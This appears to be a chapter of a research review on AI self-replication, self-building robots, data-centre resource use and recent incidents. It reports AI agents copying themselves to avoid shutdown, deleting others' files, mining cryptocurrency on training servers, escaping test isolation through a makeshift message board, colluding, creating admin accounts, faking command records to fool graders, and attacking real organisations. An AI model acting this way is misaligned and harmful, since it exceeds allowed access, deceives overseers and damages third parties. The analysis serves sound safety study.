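Hintze's evolving models contained almost no information except their own genomes. To test whether a useful model could reproduce by training its offspring, he used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small public model with 0.6 billion parameters. It could not write a suitable genome, so he fine-tuned it to output one verbatim. The genome's program generated text from the parent, then trained a new network of the same design, starting from random weights, to match the parent's predictions on that text.

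The child learned the genome well. After about a billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), most of its offspring genomes worked, and many were exact copies. It learned its parent's knowledge much less well, recovering about a third of the parent's margin over chance on seven standard tests after 2 billion tokens. For example, on a four-choice test where guessing scores 25 percent and the parent scores 65, recovering a third of the margin would mean scoring about 38 percent. A curve fitted to the data levels off at about 41 percent of the parent's margin, however much more text the child sees, but a straight line fits equally well. The child did worst on text unlike what its parent tended to write.

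Making this child took about two days on an H200, a data-centre processor that costs $100 to $200 to rent for that time, or three days on a high-end consumer graphics card. A population of 100 better children, each trained on 10 billion tokens, would occupy one such card for about four and a half years. Hintze therefore considers it infeasible for now to evolve a population of high-quality copies this way. That limit applies to an amateur but not to a large company with thousands of processors. The loss of knowledge is a more lasting obstacle than the cost, especially if it builds up over generations. Hintze measured this loss only in the first generation, though he confirmed that a genome from one child could train a grandchild.

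Many of the largest models can already write such a replicator. Given a description of the box's rules, five of nine leading models wrote genomes whose offspring could also reproduce. So did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, but none of the 18 models that Hintze ran in compressed form on local computers. A content filter blocked the request to one leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, although it had written the genomes for Hintze's own experiments as a coding agent. The smallest model to succeed had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as the model he had the resources to copy by teaching.

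Tiny replicators need few resources, however, and Hintze warns that someone could select them for exploiting a security weakness instead of for catching blocks. His models ran in a sandbox that blocked network access and stopped them from accessing each other's files, so the experiments do not show how the models would fare on the internet.

### Robots that inherit their designs

Evolution in hardware has moved more slowly. *Robot Evolution* (2021) traces its history. In 2000, the GOLEM project evolved robot bodies and control programs in simulation, then built the results. In 2005, robots made of modules called Molecubes assembled replicas of themselves, but the replicas were identical and had no genome, so they could not evolve. A Cambridge project in 2015 built and tested successive generations in hardware, one robot at a time. By 2019, the Autonomous Robot Evolution project could construct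 robots from digital genomes without manual assembly.

No 3D printer at that time could make a complete working robot. A workable system printed the body parts, and robot arms then added processors, batteries, sensors and motors from a store. The robots inherited their designs but could not make these components, which engineers of replicating machines call "vitamin parts".

Even simple robots can evolve in unwelcome directions. Lehman and colleagues report experiments with real and simulated wheeled robots that earned rewards for finding food and avoiding poison, and could signal with blue lights. When robots had learned to treat blue as a sign of food, some competitors evolved to shine it at the poison. In other experiments, robots lit up at the food but drove behind it, where the others could not see the light.

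*Robot Evolution* proposes that robots reproduce only in central facilities, which could limit their numbers, test each new robot and shut down production. It also advises checking that safe goals built into the first robots are still present in their offspring. Hintze found that inherited material can decay while the replicator keeps working, which is a good reason to make this check.

None of these experiments could show whether selection would drive AI systems to take land, power or materials from people. Tierra's memory had a fixed size, Hintze's models received a set amount of computing, and the robots relied on a stock of parts. A variant could gain a larger share of what the experimenters supplied but could not increase the total.

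## Tests of self-copying software and self-building machines

Researchers test whether an AI system can copy itself by giving it a task, a computer and a time limit, then checking whether a working copy appears. The nearest evidence on control of physical production comes from small robots that assemble or repair themselves, and from factories where robots build robots.

### Copying onto a prepared computer

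In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested 32 AI systems at Fudan University in Shanghai. Each system combined a language model with an agent scaffold, a program that lets the model run commands on a computer, read the results and plan its next steps. They chose models with public weights because a copied agent that relied on a company's server would stop working if the company switched the server off.

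The instruction was to start a new running copy in a separate container. To do this, a system had to:

1. log in and obtain the container;
2. transfer its weights and its scaffold;
3. install and start the model;
4. start the agent program that accepts new tasks.

Nobody gave the systems a procedure or helped them during a trial, and the researchers had deliberately left some necessary software off the list of requirements. A trial counted as a success if both programs ran in the new container and the copy answered a greeting. Larger models had two hours and smaller ones had 40 minutes, mostly to allow for moving the files.

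Eleven of the 32 systems copied themselves at least once in ten trials. The two best, one with 123 billion parameters and one with 32 billion, each succeeded seven times. A model with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer, succeeded three times. Systems that scored higher on a general test of ability also tended to copy themselves more often.

Ten trials are too few to rank the systems. Seven successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 35 and 93 percent, and a system that failed every time could still have a true rate of up to 26 percent. Some of the 21 systems that failed were therefore probably able to copy themselves too.

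The test's set-up matters more than its sample size. The instruction included the address and login details for the new container, which had a free data-centre processor, and the system's own folder held its start-up scripts. The task is roughly that of a technician moving a program to a new machine the employer has already bought. It takes skill, and many systems failed at it, but it involves no theft, payment or concealment.

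Pan and colleagues say their result contradicts those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested their own models and reported minimal risk. They argue, fairly, that the companies disclosed too little about their scaffolds, and that a poor scaffold can make a model look less capable than it is. But the companies also set different tasks, such as creating a Bitcoin wallet or renting a machine from a commercial cloud service, so the results don't conflict as directly as the paper suggests.

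Three further scenarios tested one of the successful systems. In one, the system read a notice that an upgrade would permanently shut it down and copied itself to another server. Pan and colleagues describe this as copying without explicit instructions, but they had told the system to try to keep itself running through the upgrade, which comes close to asking for a copy. In another scenario, they told it to prevent anyone from ending its program, and it arranged to restart automatically.

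In the remaining scenario, which is more relevant to expansion, the new container had too little disk space, and the system deleted existing files to make room for itself. It did this to complete an assigned task, but it had not been instructed to take space from other software. The paper reports successful runs rather than a success rate.

### Testing the steps separately

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, which tests the parts of self-copying separately. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy, and keeping that copy running. In the original study, the best of five models passed more than half the time in 15 of the 20 groups, but a pass required only one success in ten attempts. By calculation, a model that succeeds on 7 percent of attempts would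 pass about half the time.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives later figures for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model of early 2023 succeeded on less than 5 percent of them, while two models exceeded 60 percent by summer 2025. The leading models did best at simplified versions of the early steps, obtaining money and computing power. They did worse at installing themselves and keeping access afterwards. AISI concludes that these models are unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

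An agent that scores 60 percent on separate tasks can have a much lower chance of completing the whole process. If it has a 60 percent chance at each of four independent stages, it completes all four about 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴). If it can try each stage twice, that rises to about 50 percent (0.84⁴). The result therefore depends heavily on how many times the agent can fail and try again. Failures in a test have no consequences, but in the real world a failed identity check can close an account, and a failed break-in can alert the computer's owner.

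These tests measure ability because testers ask the model to do each task. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the UK's AISI said there was "not yet evidence" of models trying to self-replicate spontaneously.

### Results from 2026

In May 2026, the Euronews article *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* reported an experiment in which AI models, following instructions, copied themselves between deliberately vulnerable computers on a controlled network.

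Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced its own results in October. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the company removed some security steps to simplify the task. In this version, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and stronger models could complete the whole replication process. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters completed parts of it but struggled to finish, Reuters reports.

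Pan and colleagues had seen a 14-billion-parameter model copy itself the year before. Small models have not become worse since. The two tests set different tasks, and a success rate means little without a description of what the testers supplied.

Anthropic also said that small models might be only months from copying themselves onto household devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes, according to Reuters. Memory is one reason to doubt this forecast. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes even at four bits per weight, whereas a cheap television box usually has between 2 and 4 gigabytes. A model that fits on one device would need far fewer parameters than the models that struggled in Anthropic's test. A model can be split across several devices, but it would run slowly over home internet connections.

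If the forecast proved right, it would matter because copies could run without an account or a way to pay the bill, both of which they need in a data centre. A copy on a home television box would use electricity that the household buys, and few people check what software their appliances are running.

### What a prepared test leaves out

The systems in Pan and colleagues' test did not have to pay for their container, but a copy that rented its own processor would have to cover the rent. Hintze's cost figures for teaching a model's offspring imply that one data-centre processor rents for about $2 to $4 an hour. At that price, a copy would have to earn about $1,500 to $3,000 a month to keep running, and a model too large for one processor would have to earn several times as much. To grow, a population of copies would have to earn a surplus and spend it on more processors.

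Most tests also omit the task of avoiding detection. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, points out that an agent would have to send about 100 gigabytes through a company's network every time it reached a new machine. Even on a fast office connection, that takes at least 13 minutes (800 gigabits at one gigabit per second), and ordinary monitoring has a good chance of noticing it. Detection is less likely inside a cloud company or an AI laboratory, where engineers move files of that size every day.

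An agent could avoid the large transfer by leaving the weights behind. The forum essay *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that spread by copying only the small files that hold their character and memory, then run on whatever language model they can reach. Such files are easy to move and hard to notice. But if the agent relies on a company's model, the company can stop every copy by blocking its access. An agent that carries its own weights avoids this dependence but is easier to notice. Small models with public weights reduce both problems, though they are less capable.

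Tests also end within hours, whereas a population of copies would have to last for months. If each copy had a 1 percent chance per day of being discovered, crashing or running out of money, only about 16 percent would still be running after six months (0.99¹⁸⁰). The average copy would last 100 days, so each would have to produce at least one working successor in that time to keep the population from shrinking. A two-hour test can show that a copy starts, but it can't provide an estimate of how often copies fail or how often they produce working successors.

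A September 2025 study, described in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, argues that the ability to copy doesn't by itself make an agent dangerous, and that the agent's autonomy, persistence, objectives and access to tools and networks matter far more. This is right about a single copy, which can do little that the original could not, but it is less convincing about a growing population, because more copies are harder to remove, whatever their objectives.

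### How copies might earn money and find computers

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023. The security researcher Rohlf complained in *AI Replication* (October 2024) that warnings about this ability rarely examined computer science fundamentals, comparable autonomous systems or the economics. The following month, METR published an analysis that covered some of the economics.

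METR analysed "rogue" replication, in which no person or organisation controls the copies. It had expected such agents to run short of money and to have trouble obtaining processors because they lack legal standing, but it changed its mind about both. According to Longterm Wiki, which hosts a summary and part of the text, METR calculated that agents with 5 percent of the market in one kind of business email fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They could buy processors from ordinary shops or through shell companies. METR found no decisive barrier to the agents growing to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers. It also thought authorities would probably find it impractical to locate and shut down hidden groups of computers run by agents with expert security skills.

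METR's researchers reasoned about possible obstacles rather than running an experiment. They disagreed about how likely barely capable agents were to reach a dangerous scale, which they put at more than 10,000 H100 processors or their equivalent. At $2 to $4 an hour each, renting 10,000 processors works out to about $175 million to $350 million a year, which the assumed income from fraud could just about pay for. But a 5 percent share of a criminal market is a large assumption, because the agents would have to compete with experienced criminals and with other AI systems that criminals direct. Banks and police would also respond to a new gang of that size.

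Even if it fully succeeded, such a population would be very far from causing the physical harms in the threat scenario. With cooling, 10,000 H100 processors draw roughly 14 million watts, less than a millionth of the energy that people use. By simple arithmetic, that draw would have to double about 27 more times to reach a hundred times present human energy use, the level at which waste heat becomes dangerous. METR's "dangerous scale" refers to what a workforce of that size could do through crime, hacking or persuasion, not to the land or power it would use.

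METR has since studied a nearer possibility, that AI agents inside a company could start a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Such agents could use the company's processors, so they would not have to pay for computing or move their weights outside the company. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR's researchers access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies monitored those models.

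METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security measures. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months. The assessment rests partly on judgement, and the companies had some influence over it because they could redact private information or withdraw without public notice. METR's conclusion agrees with AISI's finding that models were better at the early steps of self-copying than at keeping their copies running.

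### Robots that grow and repair themselves

A physical machine cannot be copied the way a file can. In July 2025, Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University described in *Science Advances* robots that take in parts from their surroundings or from other robots, a process they call "robot metabolism". The basic part is a motorised bar that can lengthen and shorten, with magnets at both ends. A single bar can crawl along the floor. Several bars joined into flat shapes such as triangles and stars, which then folded into three-dimensional shapes.

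Robots have enlarged and repaired themselves in trials. One tetrahedral robot picked up an extra bar and used it like a walking stick, which made it over 66 percent faster downhill. In other trials, robots replaced failed bars or helped another robot take shape.

The robots made none of their own parts, so the system had no manufacturing closure. People had built each bar, including its motors, chips, magnets and battery. They also charged the batteries, placed the bars within reach and sent the commands that moved them. The robots relied on ready-made components, as von Neumann's informal machine did, but they also needed people to steer them.

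The Molecubes of 2005 worked in a similar way. A tower of four cubes built another like itself in about two and a half minutes. It drew electricity from the surface beneath it and used cubes that people had put in fixed places. In 2021, Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported a living version in *PNAS*. Small clusters of frog cells swept loose cells into piles, some of which became new clusters that did the same. The clusters needed no chips and ran on energy stored in their own cells. But people had to supply the loose cells, and the process stopped after a few generations.

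The engineer Adrian Bowyer began the RepRap project at the University of Bath in 2005 to create a 3D printer that could make parts for more printers. Early versions printed roughly half of their own parts, not counting screws and other fasteners. People bought the motors, electronics, metal rods and plastic, and assembled the printer by hand. The parts count also overstates how much of itself the machine could make, because the printed half consisted of simple plastic brackets, while the other half included everything that moved or computed. The Autonomous Robot Evolution project combined printing with automatic assembly, but it too relied on a store of finished components.

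### Factories where robots build robots

Industry has gone much further than the laboratories. The Japanese company FANUC has used robots to build robots near Mount Fuji since 2001. News reports describe a line that produced about 50 robots a day and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. ABB, a Swiss-Swedish manufacturer, opened a factory in Shanghai in 2022 where robots do much of the work of building robots.

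A line that can run for a month without supervision still carries out only one stage of production. Other firms make the chips, refine the metals and supply many of the precision gears, and power stations provide the electricity. People design the robots, maintain the line and order the materials. The line can run unattended because people have prepared everything that enters it. If deliveries stopped, production would end once the stored materials ran out.

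Makers of humanoid robots want to use their robots on their own assembly lines. Figure, a Californian company, announced a factory in March 2025 with a first line able to make up to 12,000 humanoids a year, and said that its robots would help build others. These were plans and a stated capacity, not measured output. Even if humanoids replaced everyone on the assembly line, the factory would still depend on the same suppliers of chips, gears and power.

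### Software and machines compared

| System | What it does | What still comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Agents tested by Pan and colleagues | Start a complete working copy of their software | Computer, processor, electricity, login details |
| Columbia's bar robots | Assemble, enlarge and repair themselves | Finished bars with chips and batteries, charging, human control |
| Molecubes | Assemble a replica | Finished cubes, electricity |
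| RepRap printer | Prints about half of its own parts | Motors, electronics, metal, plastic, electricity, assembly |
| FANUC's factory | Assembles industrial robots | Chips, many precision gears, materials, electricity, maintenance |

Copying software is cheap because the expensive work of developing it is already done. A 32-billion-parameter model takes up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and moving that much data costs at most a few dollars. By contrast, a factory for the most advanced chips costs more than $10 billion and takes years to build. A population of copies that doubled every week would grow from one to ten million in about 23 weeks, and its growth would soon be limited by how fast people could build more processors. Exact copies do not evolve, so they would not get better at overcoming that limit unless something changed them.

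None of these machine systems comes close to closure except the industrial economy as a whole. The bar robots cannot make the parts they assemble, and the printer can make only some parts and cannot put them together. FANUC's robots do skilled work at an industrial scale, but they are only one part of a supply chain.

However, an AI system could control production without robots that have full closure, by managing existing factories or paying their owners, much as human executives do. Neither the robot experiments nor the tests of self-copying measure that ability. In a more informative test, an agent would use a budget and real suppliers to turn a drawing of a simple machine into a finished product, while testers counted how often a person had to step in.

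## What deployed systems have done and used so far

Companies are rapidly building AI hardware because customers and investors pay for it. Separately, AI agents in training runs and security tests have taken computing access that nobody gave them. This unauthorised access uses far less land, power and water than the construction, but it is better evidence of how well people control these systems.

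### Electricity, water and land

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) and a July 2026 analysis by data researcher Hannah Ritchie. The 2025 figure is about 1.7 percent of the world's electricity. AI accounts for only part of this use, since data centres also run websites, banking and video services. The projection for 2030 is 945 to 950 TWh, a little under 3 percent of the world's electricity.

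Data centres' use of 485 TWh in a year averages 55 billion watts, or about 0.3 percent of all the energy people use. It is projected to double in about five years. At that rate, data centres would take about 75 years, or 15 doublings, to reach a hundred times present human energy use, the level at which waste heat becomes dangerous. Nobody can forecast that far ahead, but present growth is much slower than the yearly doubling in Binder's model.

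The largest AI sites draw around one gigawatt (a billion watts), so each uses nearly 9 TWh a year, about as much as 800,000 American homes. The sites take up little land. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana occupies about nine square kilometres, and the company planned for it to draw two gigawatts by 2030. At the same land use per watt, all of today's data centres would cover about 250 square kilometres. Solar panels averaging 40 watts per square metre could supply them all from about 1,400 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Greater London (our calculation). Both areas are small compared with the nearly 50 million square kilometres used for farming.

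The IEA estimates that data centres consume about 560 billion litres of water a year, including water for the power plants that supply them. That is roughly 0.014 percent of the 4,000 or so cubic kilometres of fresh water that people withdraw each year. The comparison slightly understates data centres' share of water consumption, because much of the water people withdraw flows back to rivers and is not consumed.

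These shares are tiny worldwide, but data centres cluster near fast network connections and cheap power. In Ireland, they used 22 percent of metered electricity in 2024. By late 2025, large users in Texas, most of them data centres, had asked to connect more than 200 gigawatts to the state's grid, where record demand was about 85. Many of those requests will not lead to construction, because developers often apply in several places for one project. Texas nevertheless paused grid approvals in August 2026, which shows that, at least for now, a government can slow the expansion by refusing connections.

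### Data centres in orbit

Some companies hope to avoid limits on land and power by putting data centres in space. In a suitable orbit, sunlight is almost constant, so a panel that turns 20 percent of it into electricity produces about 270 watts per square metre, nearly seven times the 40 watts it would average in a desert. At those rates, a one-gigawatt data centre would need less than four square kilometres of panels in orbit, compared with 25 in a desert.

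The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100 processor in November 2025. Google has announced plans for two prototype satellites by early 2027, and SpaceX asked American regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million computing satellites. The hardware in orbit is still extremely small compared with these plans. For comparison, a one-gigawatt data centre on the ground would hold roughly 700,000 H100s.

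Zhu and Zhu see computing in orbit as a way to keep its heat off Earth, but warn that rocket launches release heat too. A satellite has to run long enough to save more heat than its launch produced. SpaceX's Starship burns about 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift roughly 100 tonnes, releasing about 500 million joules per kilogram lifted. If each kilogram of satellite supported 50 watts of computing that would otherwise run on fuel or nuclear power on Earth, simple arithmetic suggests the satellite would offset that heat in about four months. This estimate leaves out the heat from making the rocket and its fuel, but launch heat doesn't look like a serious obstacle, and cost and repairs are harder problems.

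Moving computers into space would relieve only part of the pressure on Earth, because factories on the ground would still have to make the satellites, rockets and chips. The move would also change who could shut the computers down, since a local authority can cut power to a building but not to a satellite.

### Has competition for chips and energy begun?

In a closing note to AI systems that might read his paper, Hintze writes that competition between people and machines for chips and energy has "arguably, begun already". He cites a July 2026 article by Jeroen Kusters and colleagues at the consultancy Deloitte, *Why the memory chip crunch is greater than expected*.

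The article describes a severe shortage of memory. The cost of the main memory used in AI servers roughly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, and analysts expected it to quadruple over the year. Manufacturers have shifted production from standard memory to the kinds AI data centres need, so buyers of computers and phones are also likely to pay more. Kusters and colleagues cite a forecast that memory sales will grow from $230 billion in 2025 to more than $1 trillion in 2027, and attribute most of the growth to higher prices, with little increase in the amount of memory sold.

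The article supports only a weak form of Hintze's claim, because the competitors are companies and consumers, and no AI system placed a bid on its own behalf. It is also about chips, so the disputes over grid connections are better evidence of competition for energy. Hintze himself thinks that lineages of language models competing for computing power and energy are "still far off".

The shortage is also evidence of how fast industry can expand. Memory makers are sharply raising their investment, but a new factory often takes three to five years to build and bring to full production, so Kusters and colleagues expect no relief before 2029 or 2030. Caution may explain part of the delay, since earlier memory booms ended in gluts. Even so, an economy cannot keep doubling every year for long if it needs more of a component whose makers take several years to increase production.

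Electricity could become expensive in the same way. An H100 processor rents for about $2 to $4 an hour and draws about 1.4 kilowatts with cooling. At a typical American household price of 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about 24 cents an hour. If the price rose fivefold, that would become about $1.20, still less than the rent, so an owner who had already bought the processor would do better to keep it running. Many households could not afford such prices. An owner could therefore outbid them without wishing them harm, and without any AI system acting on its own.

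### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. If AI systems can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to take human interests into account, and those that keep relying on people will lose ground to competitors that don't.

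The losses would reinforce one another. Companies with few employees could spend their profits lobbying for laws that favour more automation. A state that taxed machines instead of wages would have less to fear from its citizens. People could formally keep their votes and property, but both could matter less each year. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI system seizing power or escaping. Land and energy would then go to whatever uses institutions rewarded.

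One objection is that people would still own the machines. If AI systems did what their owners asked, wealth might become extremely unequal, but some people would remain in charge. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that ownership depends on courts and governments, which would no longer need people either. This reply is strongest if AI systems also run those institutions.

Critics also argue that obedient AI would help people see the danger and organise against it. A voter could ask an AI adviser which policies would leave her powerless in 20 years. The advice might well be good, but a country that followed it could fall behind a rival that did not, so success would often require agreements between rivals.

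The historical evidence is mixed. Retired people produce little for the market, yet they have considerable political power because they vote. Norway earns a great deal from oil and has remained a democracy, whereas rulers in several other oil states have largely ignored their citizens. But Norway had strong institutions before it found oil, and its government still needs people to run the country. No society with such institutions has yet had an economy that needs almost no human workers.

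The evidence so far fits an early stage of the process, but it also fits an ordinary investment boom. Companies are spending enormous sums on AI because they expect people to buy the results, and Texas could still pause the connections. The argument would be stronger if governments repeatedly tried and failed to limit the growth for their citizens' sake.

### A training agent that mined cryptocurrency

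In the remaining cases, agents used computing power that nobody had chosen to give them. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by the developers of an AI agent model called ROME, reports that the model diverted processors during training. Early one morning, a firewall at Alibaba Cloud flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The developers first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder, but the alerts returned at irregular intervals over several runs. When they compared the alert times with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

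The agent had used some of the processors to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning digital money by doing calculations. It had also opened a hidden connection from a training server to an outside computer. Neither action was in its instructions or necessary for its tasks. In response, the researchers assembled training data on safe behaviour.

This is the clearest reported case of a trained agent diverting computing power to something outside its task. The researchers call the behaviour an "instrumental side effect", but mining cryptocurrency didn't help with the assigned tasks and took processors away from training. An agent gathering resources for a goal would presumably have had some use for the money, and the researchers identify none. The agent may have reproduced a pattern from its training data, since criminals often install mining programs on computers they break into. The developers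 are the only source for the account, and they give no amounts. The agent used processors that the team had already provided, and the researchers do not describe it copying itself.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its agents were involved. The company had been testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, and had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they turned a shared software store into a message board and used it to reach the internet.

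Lo and Zhao cited this evaluation as an example of agents trying to fool a grader. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a fuller account, based on a six-day visit to OpenAI by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They soon found another way to get the correct answers, but expected the grader to check how they had done it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's grader did not check how answers were produced, so the attack gained them nothing.

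The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes, and agents later obtained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster, according to OpenAI's technical report. The message board also let them pool computing power across tests that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. Some stopped working on their own tasks and instead collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group.

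That behaviour is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, but the resources were access and information on existing computers, and the agents still spent most of their effort on passing the test. Some agents refused to take part once they recognised what the others were doing. The group grew because OpenAI kept starting new batches of the evaluation, not because agents copied themselves.

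OpenAI had several chances to stop the activity earlier. In late May, a team noticed messages between agents. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After the software store failed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it, which cleared the message board. Tests resumed on 7 July, and within a day the agents had found another way to build a board.

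A new alert on 19 July led to a much larger response. OpenAI stopped the evaluation and removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. By 23 July, it believed it had shut down every workload using the main model's family, but six days later it found another version running and stopped it. It also stopped training and using the main model and others derived from it, and locked the weights in restricted storage. OpenAI could do this because the agents depended on its own processors, and it would be much harder to stop a model running on many strangers' computers.

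OpenAI's later tests suggest that its production instructions and software could have reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The company made these estimates after it knew what to look for, so they probably overstate how well the same measures would catch something unfamiliar.

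METR's inquiry mainly covered 7 to 13 July, before the agents took over the OpenAI cluster. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the long transcripts, and OpenAI could redact the findings, though METR says the report notes any important redactions. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, the agents had also created false records of commands to fool the grader. These attempts were small, but more thorough falsification could make the next investigation much less reliable.

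### Anthropic's break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Six of them had led to break-ins at three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company even after recognising in its written reasoning that the target was real.

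In another run, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an account. It tried several ways of getting money to buy one and failed, then found a free email service that didn't require a number. It used the account to publish a harmful software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the package registry's security removed it after about an hour. A single failed attempt to get money is weak evidence about whether agents could pay for their own computing, but it took this agent considerable effort to get past even a small practical obstacle.

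An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, stopping once it concluded the company was real. Anthropic says none of the models copied itself to an outside system or deliberately tried to escape. The earliest incidents dated from April, but the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case, reported by AISI on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test. This time, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

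### What passed from one system to the next

| Case | Computing gained | What spread | What lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Processors already assigned to training | No copying described | Behaviour returned over several runs | Developers traced it and prepared safety training |
| OpenAI's agents | Hugging Face servers and an OpenAI cluster | Messages, passwords and tools | Message board returned; another model reused leftovers | OpenAI shut down the models and rebuilt systems |
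| Anthropic's models | Access to three organisations' systems | One software package, to 15 systems | Package stayed online for about an hour | Registry removed the package; one model stopped itself; a later review found the rest |

None of these systems reproduced, so natural selection among copies played no part, but their behaviour did change with training. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and the company believes that unauthorised communication began as an extension of that training. Monitoring later showed that such communication, along with attempts to probe the computer systems, had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Training also rewarded some of the cheating. As in the simulated market where agents lost accuracy, the developers selected for useful traits and also got an unwanted one.

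The change across Anthropic's three models looks more encouraging, since only the newest stopped when it recognised a real target. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison. The models faced different situations, and the two newer ones account for only one run each. These cases therefore cannot show whether later generations are becoming safer, or how well testing one generation would predict the behaviour of the next.

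The OpenAI incident also shows how a danger can return without being inherited through a model's weights. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the software store, and used them to regain administrator access. Shutting down the original agents would not have prevented this. OpenAI also had to clear out what those agents had left behind, and it eventually removed the software store from that part of its research system.
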